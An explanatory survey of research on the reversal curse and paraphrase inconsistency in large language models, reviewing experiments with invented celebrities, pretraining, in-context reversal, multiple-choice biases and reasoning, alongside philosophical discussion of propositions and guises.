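# The reversal curse and paraphrase inconsistency in large language models

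## What counts as the same fact asked in two ways?

The reversal curse is a failure in which a large language model trained on a fact in one order often cannot produce it in the other. Paraphrase inconsistency is a related failure, in which the model's answer changes when someone rewords or translates the question. The best-known example of the reversal curse comes from *The Reversal Curse*, by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023). When they asked GPT-4 for the name of Tom Cruise's mother, it correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when they asked for the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it did not produce "Tom Cruise". They found the same failure with many other celebrities and their parents.

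A person who can name Tom Cruise's mother can normally also say who her son is when given her name. GPT-4 could answer the first question but not the second, so it is hard to say whether it knew who his mother was. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about a seemingly similar case, in which someone believes something about a man under one of his names but not under another. Whether the two cases are alike depends on how a model learns a fact and on when two questions are about the same fact.

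### How a model takes in a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", after which the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" one lower still. To write a text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. Models that predict each token from the tokens before it are called autoregressive and are the dominant kind.

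The probabilities come out of a large network of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, and the numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, has 175 billion adjustable numbers of this sort, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). Training consists in adjusting them until the model gives high probability to text that people actually wrote. For a text made up of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and with $\theta$ standing for all the weights together, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

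$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, given all the earlier ones. By the chain rule of probability, the terms add up to the log probability of the whole text, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Taking logarithms is convenient because it turns a product of many small numbers into a sum without changing which weights are best. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on the use of such models in physics, estimates that the training text typically contains between a hundred billion and a hundred trillion tokens.

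If every word in the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is one token, the sum contains a term for "Mary" given "Tom Cruise's mother is", a term for "Lee" given all of that plus "Mary", and a term for "Pfeiffer" given everything before it. Training on the sentence therefore makes the mother's name more likely after the son's, but the sum has no term for the son's name given the mother's. A sentence in which A precedes B trains the prediction of B from A. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the prediction of A from B is a different conditional probability. The sentence does not directly reinforce it.

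A model could assign a high probability to B coming next after A and a negligible probability to A coming next after B without being incoherent. Bayes' rule relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A and the base rates, but only when both conditionals concern the same events. These two probabilities concern different strings of text, one in which B follows A and one in which A follows B.

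A model can also get a fact from its context, which is the text it is given when it answers. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in its context. The reversal curse applies only to facts the model must recall from its weights.

Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on, so it is hard to say in what order the parts of a given fact appeared in its training data. Researchers get around this by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a small set of their own texts. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that the objective stays the same and only the quantity of text shrinks. The texts can be about invented people, so that no model could have already learned the facts in the opposite order. For example, Berglund and colleagues used a sentence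 that named a fictional "Daphne Barrington" as the director of "A Journey Through Time", a work they also made up.

### Propositions and guises

When a German speaker says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker says "Snow is white", they have said the same thing. Philosophers call the thing they said a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) describes propositions as the things that are primarily true or false and as the things people believe. The two speakers can therefore share a belief even though they use different sentences.

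Suppose a man has a neighbour he knows as Bill, and every Thursday he reads the chess column in the local paper without knowing that Bill writes it under the name W. J. Orton. He would say that W. J. Orton is very good at chess, but if asked whether Bill is, he would say he had never thought about it. His answers differ because he does not realise that Bill and Orton are the same person, not because he has forgotten something or is being illogical. Once he learns who Orton is, he can answer both questions.

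A guise is one of these ways in which a thing, or a proposition about it, is presented to a thinker. Salmón (2023) uses the term "proposition guises" in this sense in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn't He?*, and holds that a person can believe a proposition under one guise and withhold belief from it under another. On his view, the man already believes that Bill is good at chess, but only under the guise that goes with "Orton". Others deny that there is a single proposition. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* is Lois Lane, who thinks that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. Followers of the logician Gottlob Frege say that she has two different thoughts about one man. For now it is enough that both camps agree that the person thinks of one object in two ways without recognizing that it is the same object.

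### Reversing, rewording and translating

Studies of language models change the form of a question in three main ways.

| Change | Example | What stays the same | What may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed order | "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" / "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" | The two people and the tie between them | The answer; the word for the relation; the number of correct answers |
| Rewording | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" / "Which venue saw the debut of Oasis?" | The language and, if the paraphrase is good, the answer | Emphasis; shades of meaning ("debut" might suggest a first record) |
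| Translation | "Is London pretty?" / "Londres est-elle jolie ?" | The thing asked about and, if the translation is good, the answer | The names; words without an exact counterpart |

Reversal needs the most care, because only some sentences of the form "A is B" can be reversed. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" is reversible because the description fits exactly one person. "Anna is a doctor" only says that Anna is one of the doctors, so a model that learned this sentence would not be making a mistake if it failed to answer "Anna" when asked for the name of a doctor. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave each of their invented people a description meant to fit only that person.

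Many facts are relations between two things rather than identities, and swapping the names in a relational sentence can make a true sentence false. Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, but it is false that Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother. A swap preserves truth when the relation is symmetric, meaning that it holds from y to x whenever it holds from x to y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) gives "being married to" as an example. "Loving" is not symmetric, since love may be unrequited, and neither is "being taller than", since two people cannot each be taller than the other. Reversing a fact of these kinds correctly requires the converse, which is the relation that y bears to x whenever x bears the original one to y. "Below" is the converse of "above", and "child of" is the converse of "parent of". "Mother of" and "son of" are not converses, because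 a mother's child may be a daughter and a son also has a father. A mother may also have several sons, in which case a question about "her son" has more than one right answer.

Badly written questions could therefore produce apparent reversal failures. To prevent this, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) checked every question against web searches and discarded the whole fact if any of its questions was ambiguous or had a second answer, which cut about 5,000 candidate facts to 2,150. The facts came from Wikipedia pages, and the paper calls the item that appears first in the source text the subject and the later one the object. A forward question (the paper calls it "direct") asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. "Forward" refers only to the order in that source text, and a model may well have seen the same fact in the opposite order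 elsewhere.

Even a clean reversal leaves open whether "Mary is a parent of Tom" and "Tom is a child of Mary" express one proposition or two. On one theory, a proposition is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which it is true. The two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, so they express one proposition. But this theory also implies that "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" express one proposition, since both are true in every possible world, and many philosophers have found that hard to accept. On the main rival theory, propositions are made of parts that correspond to the parts of the sentence. If "parent of" and "child of" contribute different parts, there are two propositions, each of which follows from the other. The choice of theory hardly matters to someone who wants a reliable chatbot, but it affects how we describe belief.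 A thinker who accepts one sentence and not the other has met a single proposition in two forms on the first theory, but has failed to draw a very easy inference on the second.

A forward question and its reverse have different correct answers, so a tester has to check each answer against the truth. A paraphrase or translation should get the same answer as the original question, so the tester can check consistency by comparing the two answers, although a model that names the same wrong club both times also counts as consistent.

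Translating a question can also change the names in it. Salmón discusses Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke, who grows up speaking French and later learns English by immersion. Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie" but rejects "London is pretty" because he does not realise that both names refer to the same city. He has the same problem as the man with the chess-playing neighbour, and it comes from the names. If a model answers correctly about "London" and wrongly about "Londres", the cause might be the language or the name, and a test that changes both at once cannot separate the two.

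### What a wrong answer can mean

If the questions are sound and a model still answers only one correctly, there are three possible explanations. The model may never have learned the fact, and may have got the one answer right by luck or from some other clue. It may have learned the fact but fail to retrieve it when the question is asked in the other form. Or it may not treat the two questions as the same, much as the man does not connect what he is asked about Bill with what he knows about Orton. Distinguishing between these explanations requires more evidence than an accuracy score.

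Calderon and colleagues offer a workable test for whether a model hasn't learned a fact or just can't retrieve it. They show the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and let it continue, or they put a forward question at the end of the passage. If more than half of the gradable answers are right on either task, the fact counts as encoded, meaning that some prompt that doesn't supply the fact can elicit it. A fact is recalled when the particular question being asked elicits it. They say a model "knows" a fact only if it succeeds on all four questions, two forward and two reverse, with each pair in two different wordings. The model may not reason step by step during the encoding test, since it might then work out the answer from other things it has stored. Passing is good evidence that the model has stored something, especially because the chosen facts are hard to guess,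 but failing is weaker evidence that it hasn't, since they acknowledge that their tasks may miss encoded facts.

It is less clear what a model has stored when it passes the test. Both the test and the training objective run forward, from the earlier item to the later one. A model that correctly continues "Tom Cruise's mother is" has stored something that leads from the son to the mother. This could be called the fact, in which case failing the reverse question is a retrieval failure, or a one-way association, in which case the model never learned what the reverse question requires. If the right name is no likelier than a random one when the question is reversed, it is harder to argue that the model has the answer but cannot retrieve it.

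A model may also fail to state a fact that it has learned. It is trained to predict what people would write, which may not be true, and Berglund and colleagues concede that a model might have made the inference in training and still not "tell us" when asked. Developers may also have trained a chatbot not to give out information about private individuals. If so, its refusal to name somebody's son is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the name.

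The remaining possibility is that the model does not treat the questions as the same. This could mean that it has no grasp of converses, and cannot pass from "x is the parent of y" to "y is the child of x". Its success when the fact is in the context counts against that. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments designed to separate a failure to understand inverse relations from the effect of the order of the training text, and attributes reversal failures to the order. A subtler version is that the model can apply the rule to sentences in front of it, but nothing in its weights connects what it uses for one question with what it uses for the other. This is hard to distinguish from a plain failure of retrieval by looking at answers alone. With the man and his neighbour, we can check by telling the man that Bill is W. J. Orton and asking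 again. The Tom Cruise case has no obvious counterpart, because there is no second name for either person that GPT-4 failed to recognise.

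## Do models trained on "A is B" learn "B is A"?

Experiments with invented facts can show whether a model that sees a fact in one order also learns it in the other, which the Tom Cruise example cannot. Their results mostly agree. A model answering from its weights almost never produces the reversed fact, while a model with the original sentence in its context usually does. On multiple-choice questions, the outcome depends on whether the training sentences began with a name.

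### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up pairs of names and descriptions, then split the pairs at random into three groups of 30. In the first group, every training sentence gave the name before the description, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington. In the second, every sentence gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third group appeared in both orders, in separate sentences, to give the models a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times in each order its group used, which made 3,600 short texts.

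They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these texts and then asked about the first two groups in wordings that the training texts did not contain. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Order in the training sentences | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

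The two forward scores differ partly because a name is easier to match exactly than a whole description. The model had clearly learned something about both groups but could use almost none of it in the opposite direction.

A model could score zero and still have learned something, because training might have made "Daphne Barrington" a much more likely answer to a question about the director of "A Journey Through Time" without making it the most likely. "The Reversal Curse" tested for this by comparing the log probability of the correct name with that of a random name, using the name-first group and twelve fine-tuning runs (three for each of four model sizes). No run showed a statistically significant difference. The random name had a slightly higher average log probability in eleven of the twelve runs, so there is no sign of a small benefit that the tests were too weak to detect.

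The researchers included the paraphrases and the group that appeared in both orders to help the models learn the reverse, but the failure remained. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, over a range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Changing the learning rate and batch size, two settings that govern how training adjusts the weights, didn't help either. The researchers tried 20 combinations of these settings on the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 on a 7-billion-parameter model from Llama-1, a family of models made by Meta.

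More data didn't help either. With 100 people per group and 100 paraphrases of each fact, the training set grew to 40,000 texts. The smallest GPT-3 model then answered 99.9% of the forward questions about the description-first group and none of the reverse questions about either group. But it answered only 9.8% of the forward questions about the name-first group, so its failure to reverse those facts is weak evidence of the reversal curse.

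Berglund and colleagues give a reason to expect models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A", even though the training objective has no term for the reverse prediction. People who write "A is B" often write "B is A" as well, sometimes in the same document. A model that had learned this pattern would therefore predict text more accurately if it raised the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B".

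Another of their experiments used instructions instead of descriptions. Some Llama-1 models were trained on instructions that gave the question first: answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". Others were trained on instructions that gave the answer first: answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see that question. Each training set covered 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, it also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction.

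On the other 100 questions, all the models scored above 80% if the instructions had put the question first and below 7% if they had put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the few successes in the second case to chance, since a model that repeats a suitable answer from its training will occasionally be right. The task involves no converse relations and no descriptions that might fit two people, so objections about badly chosen facts do not apply to it.

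### Training from scratch

Fine-tuning may be a poor way of teaching a model new facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The name always came first in each biography, and six sentences gave the person's date of birth, city of birth, university, major, employer and place of work.

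They then trained the models on reverse questions and answers for half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could therefore learn what a reverse question asks for from the examples for 50,000 people. The easiest questions gave all six facts about a person and asked only for the first name.

Reverse accuracy was still close to zero, even when each person had five differently worded biographies, with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the front of every sentence. Models trained on five shuffled biographies per person answered more than 96.6% of forward questions correctly on average. Reverse accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the facts before the name, in which case the question no longer reversed the training order. Allen-Zhu and Li got the same result with biographies of millions of people and with larger models of several designs. They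 concluded that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period".

Their models were small by commercial standards and were trained on little besides biographies. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, examined models with up to 52 billion parameters that had gone through ordinary pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. An influence function estimates how much adding a given text to the training data would change a model's probability of producing a chosen output. It avoids retraining the model by using a linear approximation around the trained weights.

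One test used an invented country and politician to find sentences that would make the model more likely to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences stating this fact in various wordings had a strong influence when the name came last, but a much weaker one when it came first. Deleting the words about Astrobia's first president left this weaker influence unchanged, so it had nothing to do with the presidency. Seeing the string "Zorald Pfaff" apparently makes a model somewhat more likely to write it, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

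Translation showed the same pattern. In one example, English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on the model's ability to translate English into Mandarin. With the Mandarin first, the influence was 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

These figures are estimates of what a small change to the training data would do. Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might learn to generalise across word orders through processes that a linear approximation misses. Their method also covered only some of the weights. But the method and the fine-tuning experiments have quite different weaknesses, so the agreement between their results is more convincing.

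### When the sentence is in the context

Models can fail to reverse facts learned through fine-tuning but succeed when the facts are in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models three worked examples of the task, followed by a statement about one of the invented celebrities and a question in the opposite order. All four model sizes scored 100% on both groups, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% on one. After fine-tuning on the same facts, models of these sizes had failed almost completely.

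This test is fairly easy, because a model could do well by copying the name from the nearest sentence. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran a harder version on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Using the same invented celebrities, they either fine-tuned the model on the training texts or put the whole training set in its context. They then gave it a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names, one of them correct. The question did not list the names.

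With the training set in its context, the model scored almost perfectly. Without it, the model scored about 25% before fine-tuning, the same as guessing, and near zero afterward. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it always chose names that had come at the end of training sentences, where it had learned to produce them. Daphne Barrington and the others in the name-first group had appeared only at the beginning.

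A zero score is therefore hard to interpret, because a strong preference for certain names could hide a weak link between a description and the right name. In one of their smaller experiments, Berglund and colleagues trained a Llama-1 model on 30 wordings of the fact about Daphne Barrington, then measured how well it predicted her name after the right description and after wrong ones. The model did no better with the right description, and a preference for other names could not affect the comparison because the name was the same each time. This evidence is limited because it concerns a single fact and because the training method, prompt tuning, adjusts a set of extra inputs to the model and leaves its weights unchanged.

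Lampinen and colleagues also found that reversal in context is sometimes harder. They made up 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and asked the model to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The model still did better with the comparisons in context than after fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin. Performance in context also fell considerably when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. The model seems to have trouble using a long context full of unfamiliar words.

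Their most important qualification concerns fine-tuning itself. They compiled facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so that the model could not rely on its earlier training. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". The training set was 2,200 short documents in various styles, many of them resembling encyclopedia articles. Some test questions reversed a trained fact, so that a model trained on "gruds are a type of abmes" had to select the statement that abmes include gruds. The wrong options were true of other things in the dataset, which made the answer hard to guess from the wording.

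After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did better than chance on these reversals, though considerably worse than when the documents were in its context. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it inferred the answers from related facts instead of reversing the original sentences. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which suggests that eagles are birds. Even so, Allen-Zhu and Li's "period" was too strong. Models seem to learn a fact in only one direction when it stands alone in the training text, but they can sometimes answer the reverse question correctly when the text also includes related facts.

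### Multiple choice and the pull of names

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, asked whether a model could reverse a fact if the question listed the possible answers. They fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on Berglund and colleagues' name-first and description-first groups, then tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the scores of LLaMA2-13B-chat, another Meta model. For open questions, the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's response.

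| Question | Trained with the name first | Trained with the description first |
|---|---|---|
| Open: name given, description wanted | 95.6% | 5.7% |
| Open: description given, name wanted | 2.2% | 91.0% |
| Multiple choice: name given, description wanted | 66.8% | 25.5% |
| Multiple choice: description given, name wanted | 70.3% | 27.8% |

The open questions reproduce the reversal curse, but the multiple-choice results are stranger. When the name had come first in training, the model could pick the right name for a description about 70% of the time, although it almost never produced that name in answer to an open question. When the description had come first, the model did hardly better than chance on multiple-choice questions in either direction. For example, it could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" in answer to an open question, but not when his name was one of four options. The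 other five models and two with 70 billion parameters behaved the same way.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "thinking bias", meaning that when a question contains names, the model uses the names to recall facts. For example, to choose the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" from four people, it recalls what it has learned about each of them and looks for a match with the description in the question. This works if the training text put names before descriptions, but fails if descriptions came first, because the reversal curse prevents the model from recalling the descriptions from the names. Starting from the description in the question would have led to the answer, but the model doesn't do this.

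To test the idea, they first asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, and counted how often that fact had a name as its subject. For models trained on the invented celebrities, the share was about 70% to 100%, depending on the model and the kind of question. For real celebrities, with the original chat models, it was at least 90%. One model fine-tuned on description-first sentences about Uriah Hawthorne wrote that "Abyssal Melodies" was the work of Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, and chose him.

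What a model writes before its answer may not reflect how it reaches the answer, and English sentences about people often start with a name anyway. Lin and colleagues therefore also looked inside two of the models. They used a saliency score, which measures how much each token contributes to the prediction through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens in the text. For layer $l$ of the network it is

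$$I_l = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,l}$ is the matrix of attention weights from head $h$ of layer $l$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error, and $\odot$ multiplies corresponding entries. An entry of the result is large if the model attends heavily to a token and changing that attention would affect its answer. In the middle and later layers, names contributed more than descriptions, whether the names were in the question or among the options.

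Names are usually shorter than descriptions, which might make them easier to use as a starting point. To test this, Lin and colleagues made up long names that averaged 21.8 tokens, against 19.2 for the descriptions, and the pattern persisted. It also appeared in a new dataset about invented novels, where models did well on multiple-choice questions only if the title had come before the plot in training. The bias therefore does not seem to be limited to people's names.

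The cause of this bias is less certain. In a sample of Wikipedia sentences that mentioned a person by name, 76.9% had a name as their subject, so models may start from names because their training text usually does. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that testing this properly would require a model's full training data or training a new model from scratch. Longer training did not remove the bias, and training on sample multiple-choice questions helped only with the people those questions were about.

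Lin and colleagues take the multiple-choice successes as evidence that models can grasp that the name and the description refer to the same person. That may be right, but their own explanation suggests a more modest reading. If the model recalls the description for each of the four names and picks the name whose description matches the question, its weights need only store the link from name to description. The successes therefore do not show that it has also stored a link from description to name.

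### From invented facts to ordinary training

The experiments show that training on a fact in one order is generally not enough for a model to recall it in the other. The models had learned something, since they succeeded on forward questions, and they could reverse a fact when it was given in context.

It is less clear how far this carries over to facts that a commercial model learns in pretraining. Fine-tuning on invented celebrities is short and repetitive, and it presents each fact in isolation. In ordinary text, a fact about a well-known person appears alongside many others, and Lampinen and colleagues' results with animal categories suggest that this can help with reversal. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that the failure does not depend on fine-tuning, but their training text was far more uniform than internet text. Grosse and colleagues studied models that had learned from ordinary text,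 but relied on estimates.

The models tested are also old by now. Even the 2025 study by Lampinen and colleagues used a model from 2024, and they left open how newer models that reason before answering would behave. Berglund and colleagues concede that another training method might avoid the problem, since failed attempts, however many, can't rule this out.

The experiments also don't show how often people will run into the failure. Berglund and colleagues point out that large training sets repeat useful facts many times and in different orders, so a model may have learned both directions separately. It would then answer the forward and reverse questions correctly without inferring one from the other. The failure should be easiest to see with facts that people nearly always write in the same order.

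## Do deployed models fail on reversed questions about real people and things?

Celebrities' parents are a good test of deployed models because they appear mostly in texts about their famous children. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs.

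### One success in ten tries

The reverse question was "Name a child of" followed by the parent's name, so GPT-4 could answer correctly by naming the celebrity's brother or sister. To allow for this, Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times, with settings that let the answer vary, and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. This rule is generous, since a model with a 5% chance of giving the celebrity's name on each try would pass about 40% of the time.

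The caption of one of their charts gives GPT-4's reverse score as 28% instead of 33%, without explaining the difference. They scored GPT-3.5, an older model on the same chart, by averaging over its ten answers, so the 28% is probably GPT-4's average. If so, GPT-4 was right on about 85% of its tries for the pairs it got right at least once. That would mean it could either name the child fairly reliably or not at all, and the extra tries made little difference.

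The 79% is a share of all the questions about parents, but the 33% is a share of only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100%.

### Other explanations for the gap

Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative because they did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on. At least four factors besides the reversal curse could have affected the gap.

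Testing only the pairs for which GPT-4 answered the forward question correctly makes the gap look larger, because its score would probably fall on a second set of questions even if they were no harder. But this can't explain the whole gap. With two parents for each celebrity, there were 2,000 possible pairs, and GPT-4 named the child in about 520 of the 1,573 that were kept. Even if it had named the child in all 427 others, its reverse score would have been 47%, still far below its forward score of 79%.

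Fame could widen or narrow the gap. A question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer starts from a name that is rare in training data, and a model that retrieves little from rare names would do badly on it regardless of word order. But the answer is a famous name, which is easier to produce than an obscure one.

Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, tested how fame affects the answers of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to pick a person's parent or child from a list of names. Seo and Lim scored the names using a sentence that began with either the child ("X's parent is") or the parent ("Y's child is"). Starting with the child gave more correct answers when the child had an English Wikipedia article. For 1,024 facts in which only the parent had an article, starting with the parent worked better. Both results held whether the task was to find the parent or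 the child.

So models don't have a general problem with naming a child when given the parent. Seo and Lim suggest that texts about a well-known person usually make that person the subject of the sentence. If they are right, fame matters partly because it determines word order, and the two will be hard to separate in any test on real celebrities. Their two sets of facts also differed in period and in the kinds of names, so they don't claim to have isolated the cause.

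If OpenAI trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, GPT-4 may have applied this too broadly to celebrities' parents, which would widen the gap. The prompt also instructed it to answer "I don't know" when it had no answer, and Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly different prompt might have raised its score. They therefore ran the test on Llama-1 models that had only been pretrained. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. This result also counts against the selection effect, since GPT-4 had chosen the pairs and the Llama models were not guaranteed to know the parents. It doesn't show how much of GPT-4's gap came from privacy training.

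GPT-4's training data is unknown, but it may have included some of the facts with the parent's name first, which probably narrowed the gap. The 33% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4 can reverse a fact it learned in only one order. That rate could be close to zero, as it was for models fine-tuned on invented celebrities.

### Facts that models store but don't recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 newer models on their 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked every question eight times and counted it as answered if more than half of the gradable answers were correct, a much stricter rule than one success in ten. The table gives their results for five of the models. "Known" means the model answered both forward and both reverse questions about the fact. "Reasoning" means the model wrote intermediate text before answering.

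| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |

The strongest models can complete nearly all the facts when given their original context but often fail when asked about them without it. Reverse questions account for much of this failure. GPT-5 without reasoning answered both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions; Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40% to 50% of the facts they didn't know.

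Restricting the comparison to encoded facts might favour forward questions, because the encoding test and the forward question have the same answer. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all the facts, and reverse questions were still substantially harder. The pattern also held when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people and places with places.

Rare facts are also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited. This makes it more plausible that GPT-4 scored low partly because celebrities' parents are obscure.

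GPT-5's 9-point gap is far smaller than GPT-4's gap on celebrities, but the two tests are too different for the comparison to show progress. The later test used many kinds of facts, and some of its reverse questions contain an extra clue. For example, many films could have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about "There's Still Tomorrow" also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. A model could identify the film from her name alone.

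The disadvantage disappeared on multiple-choice questions. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But as with Lin and colleagues' invented celebrities, a one-way association would be enough to answer these questions, because the model can start from each option and check whether it leads to the item in the question.

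### Proposing candidates and checking them

A model that reasons before it answers can answer a reversed question by listing candidates and checking each one. Suppose someone asks for a child of Susana Dosamantes, and the model has learned the relationship only in the other direction, that the singer Paulina Rubio's mother is Susana Dosamantes. The name "Dosamantes" doesn't bring up "Rubio" directly. But if the model has also learned that Dosamantes was a Mexican actress, it can list Mexican performers, such as Diego Luna, Odiseo Bichir and Paulina Rubio, and recall each one's mother. Rubio's mother matches the name in the question, so the model can answer "Paulina Rubio".

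Seo and Lim used this example in a version of the procedure that involves no written reasoning. For a parent $p$ and each candidate child $c$, they computed

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{|p|}\log P(p \mid \text{“}c\text{'s parent is”})$$

where $|p|$ is the number of tokens in the parent's name. The candidate with the highest score is the answer. Averaged over four models, this put Rubio first among 17 candidates. Scoring the children's names after "Susana Dosamantes's child is" put Luna first, partly because his name is more probable than Rubio's in any context. Correcting for how common each name is went too far and put Bichir first.

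If a model had a single coherent set of probabilities about who is whose child, the correction would have worked. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(c \mid p)}{P(c)} = \frac{P(p \mid c)}{P(p)}$$

and since $P(p)$ is the same for every candidate, both sides would rank the candidates in the same order. The models ranked them differently depending on which sentence they completed. For 512 parents whom Seo and Lim had not screened for the models' forward knowledge, each with a list of 64 names, checking in the forward direction found a true child 87.9% of the time. The best corrected score in the reverse direction managed 74.6%. When the models had to find candidates in the full stock of names, forward checking was right 66.2% of the time and corrected reverse scoring 39.1%. Asked outright to complete the reverse sentence, they rarely named a true child.

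Proposing candidates can be the hard part. Even when the models could search the full list of names, their shortlists included a true child for only about 81% of the parents. A model reasoning in words has no such list and must generate the candidates itself. If it recalls nothing else about "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it has little to narrow the search.

### How much reasoning helps

Reasoning raised GPT-5's score on reverse questions by 19 points and its score on forward questions by 12, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues found that the gap narrowed in nine of the 13 models. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 models. The Gemma models had no special training in reasoning and were only prompted to work step by step.

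Models trained to reason also became more consistent, so these gains don't come simply from trying a wider range of answers. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find a stored fact rather than work out the answer from other facts. But the results fit candidate checking just as well. Checking whether Rubio's mother is Dosamantes requires the fact in question, so it too would work mostly for encoded facts.

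In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps with simple factual questions, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models produced correct answers that they almost never gave with it off, even in 100 tries. The written reasoning often listed candidate answers or recalled related facts.

Some of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The extra text apparently lets the model do more computation. Beyond a certain length, more filler reduced accuracy, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

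The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from a model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of about the same length. In one case, it could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the other kings. Recalling related facts can thus make an answer easier to reach even if the model never checks a list of candidates.

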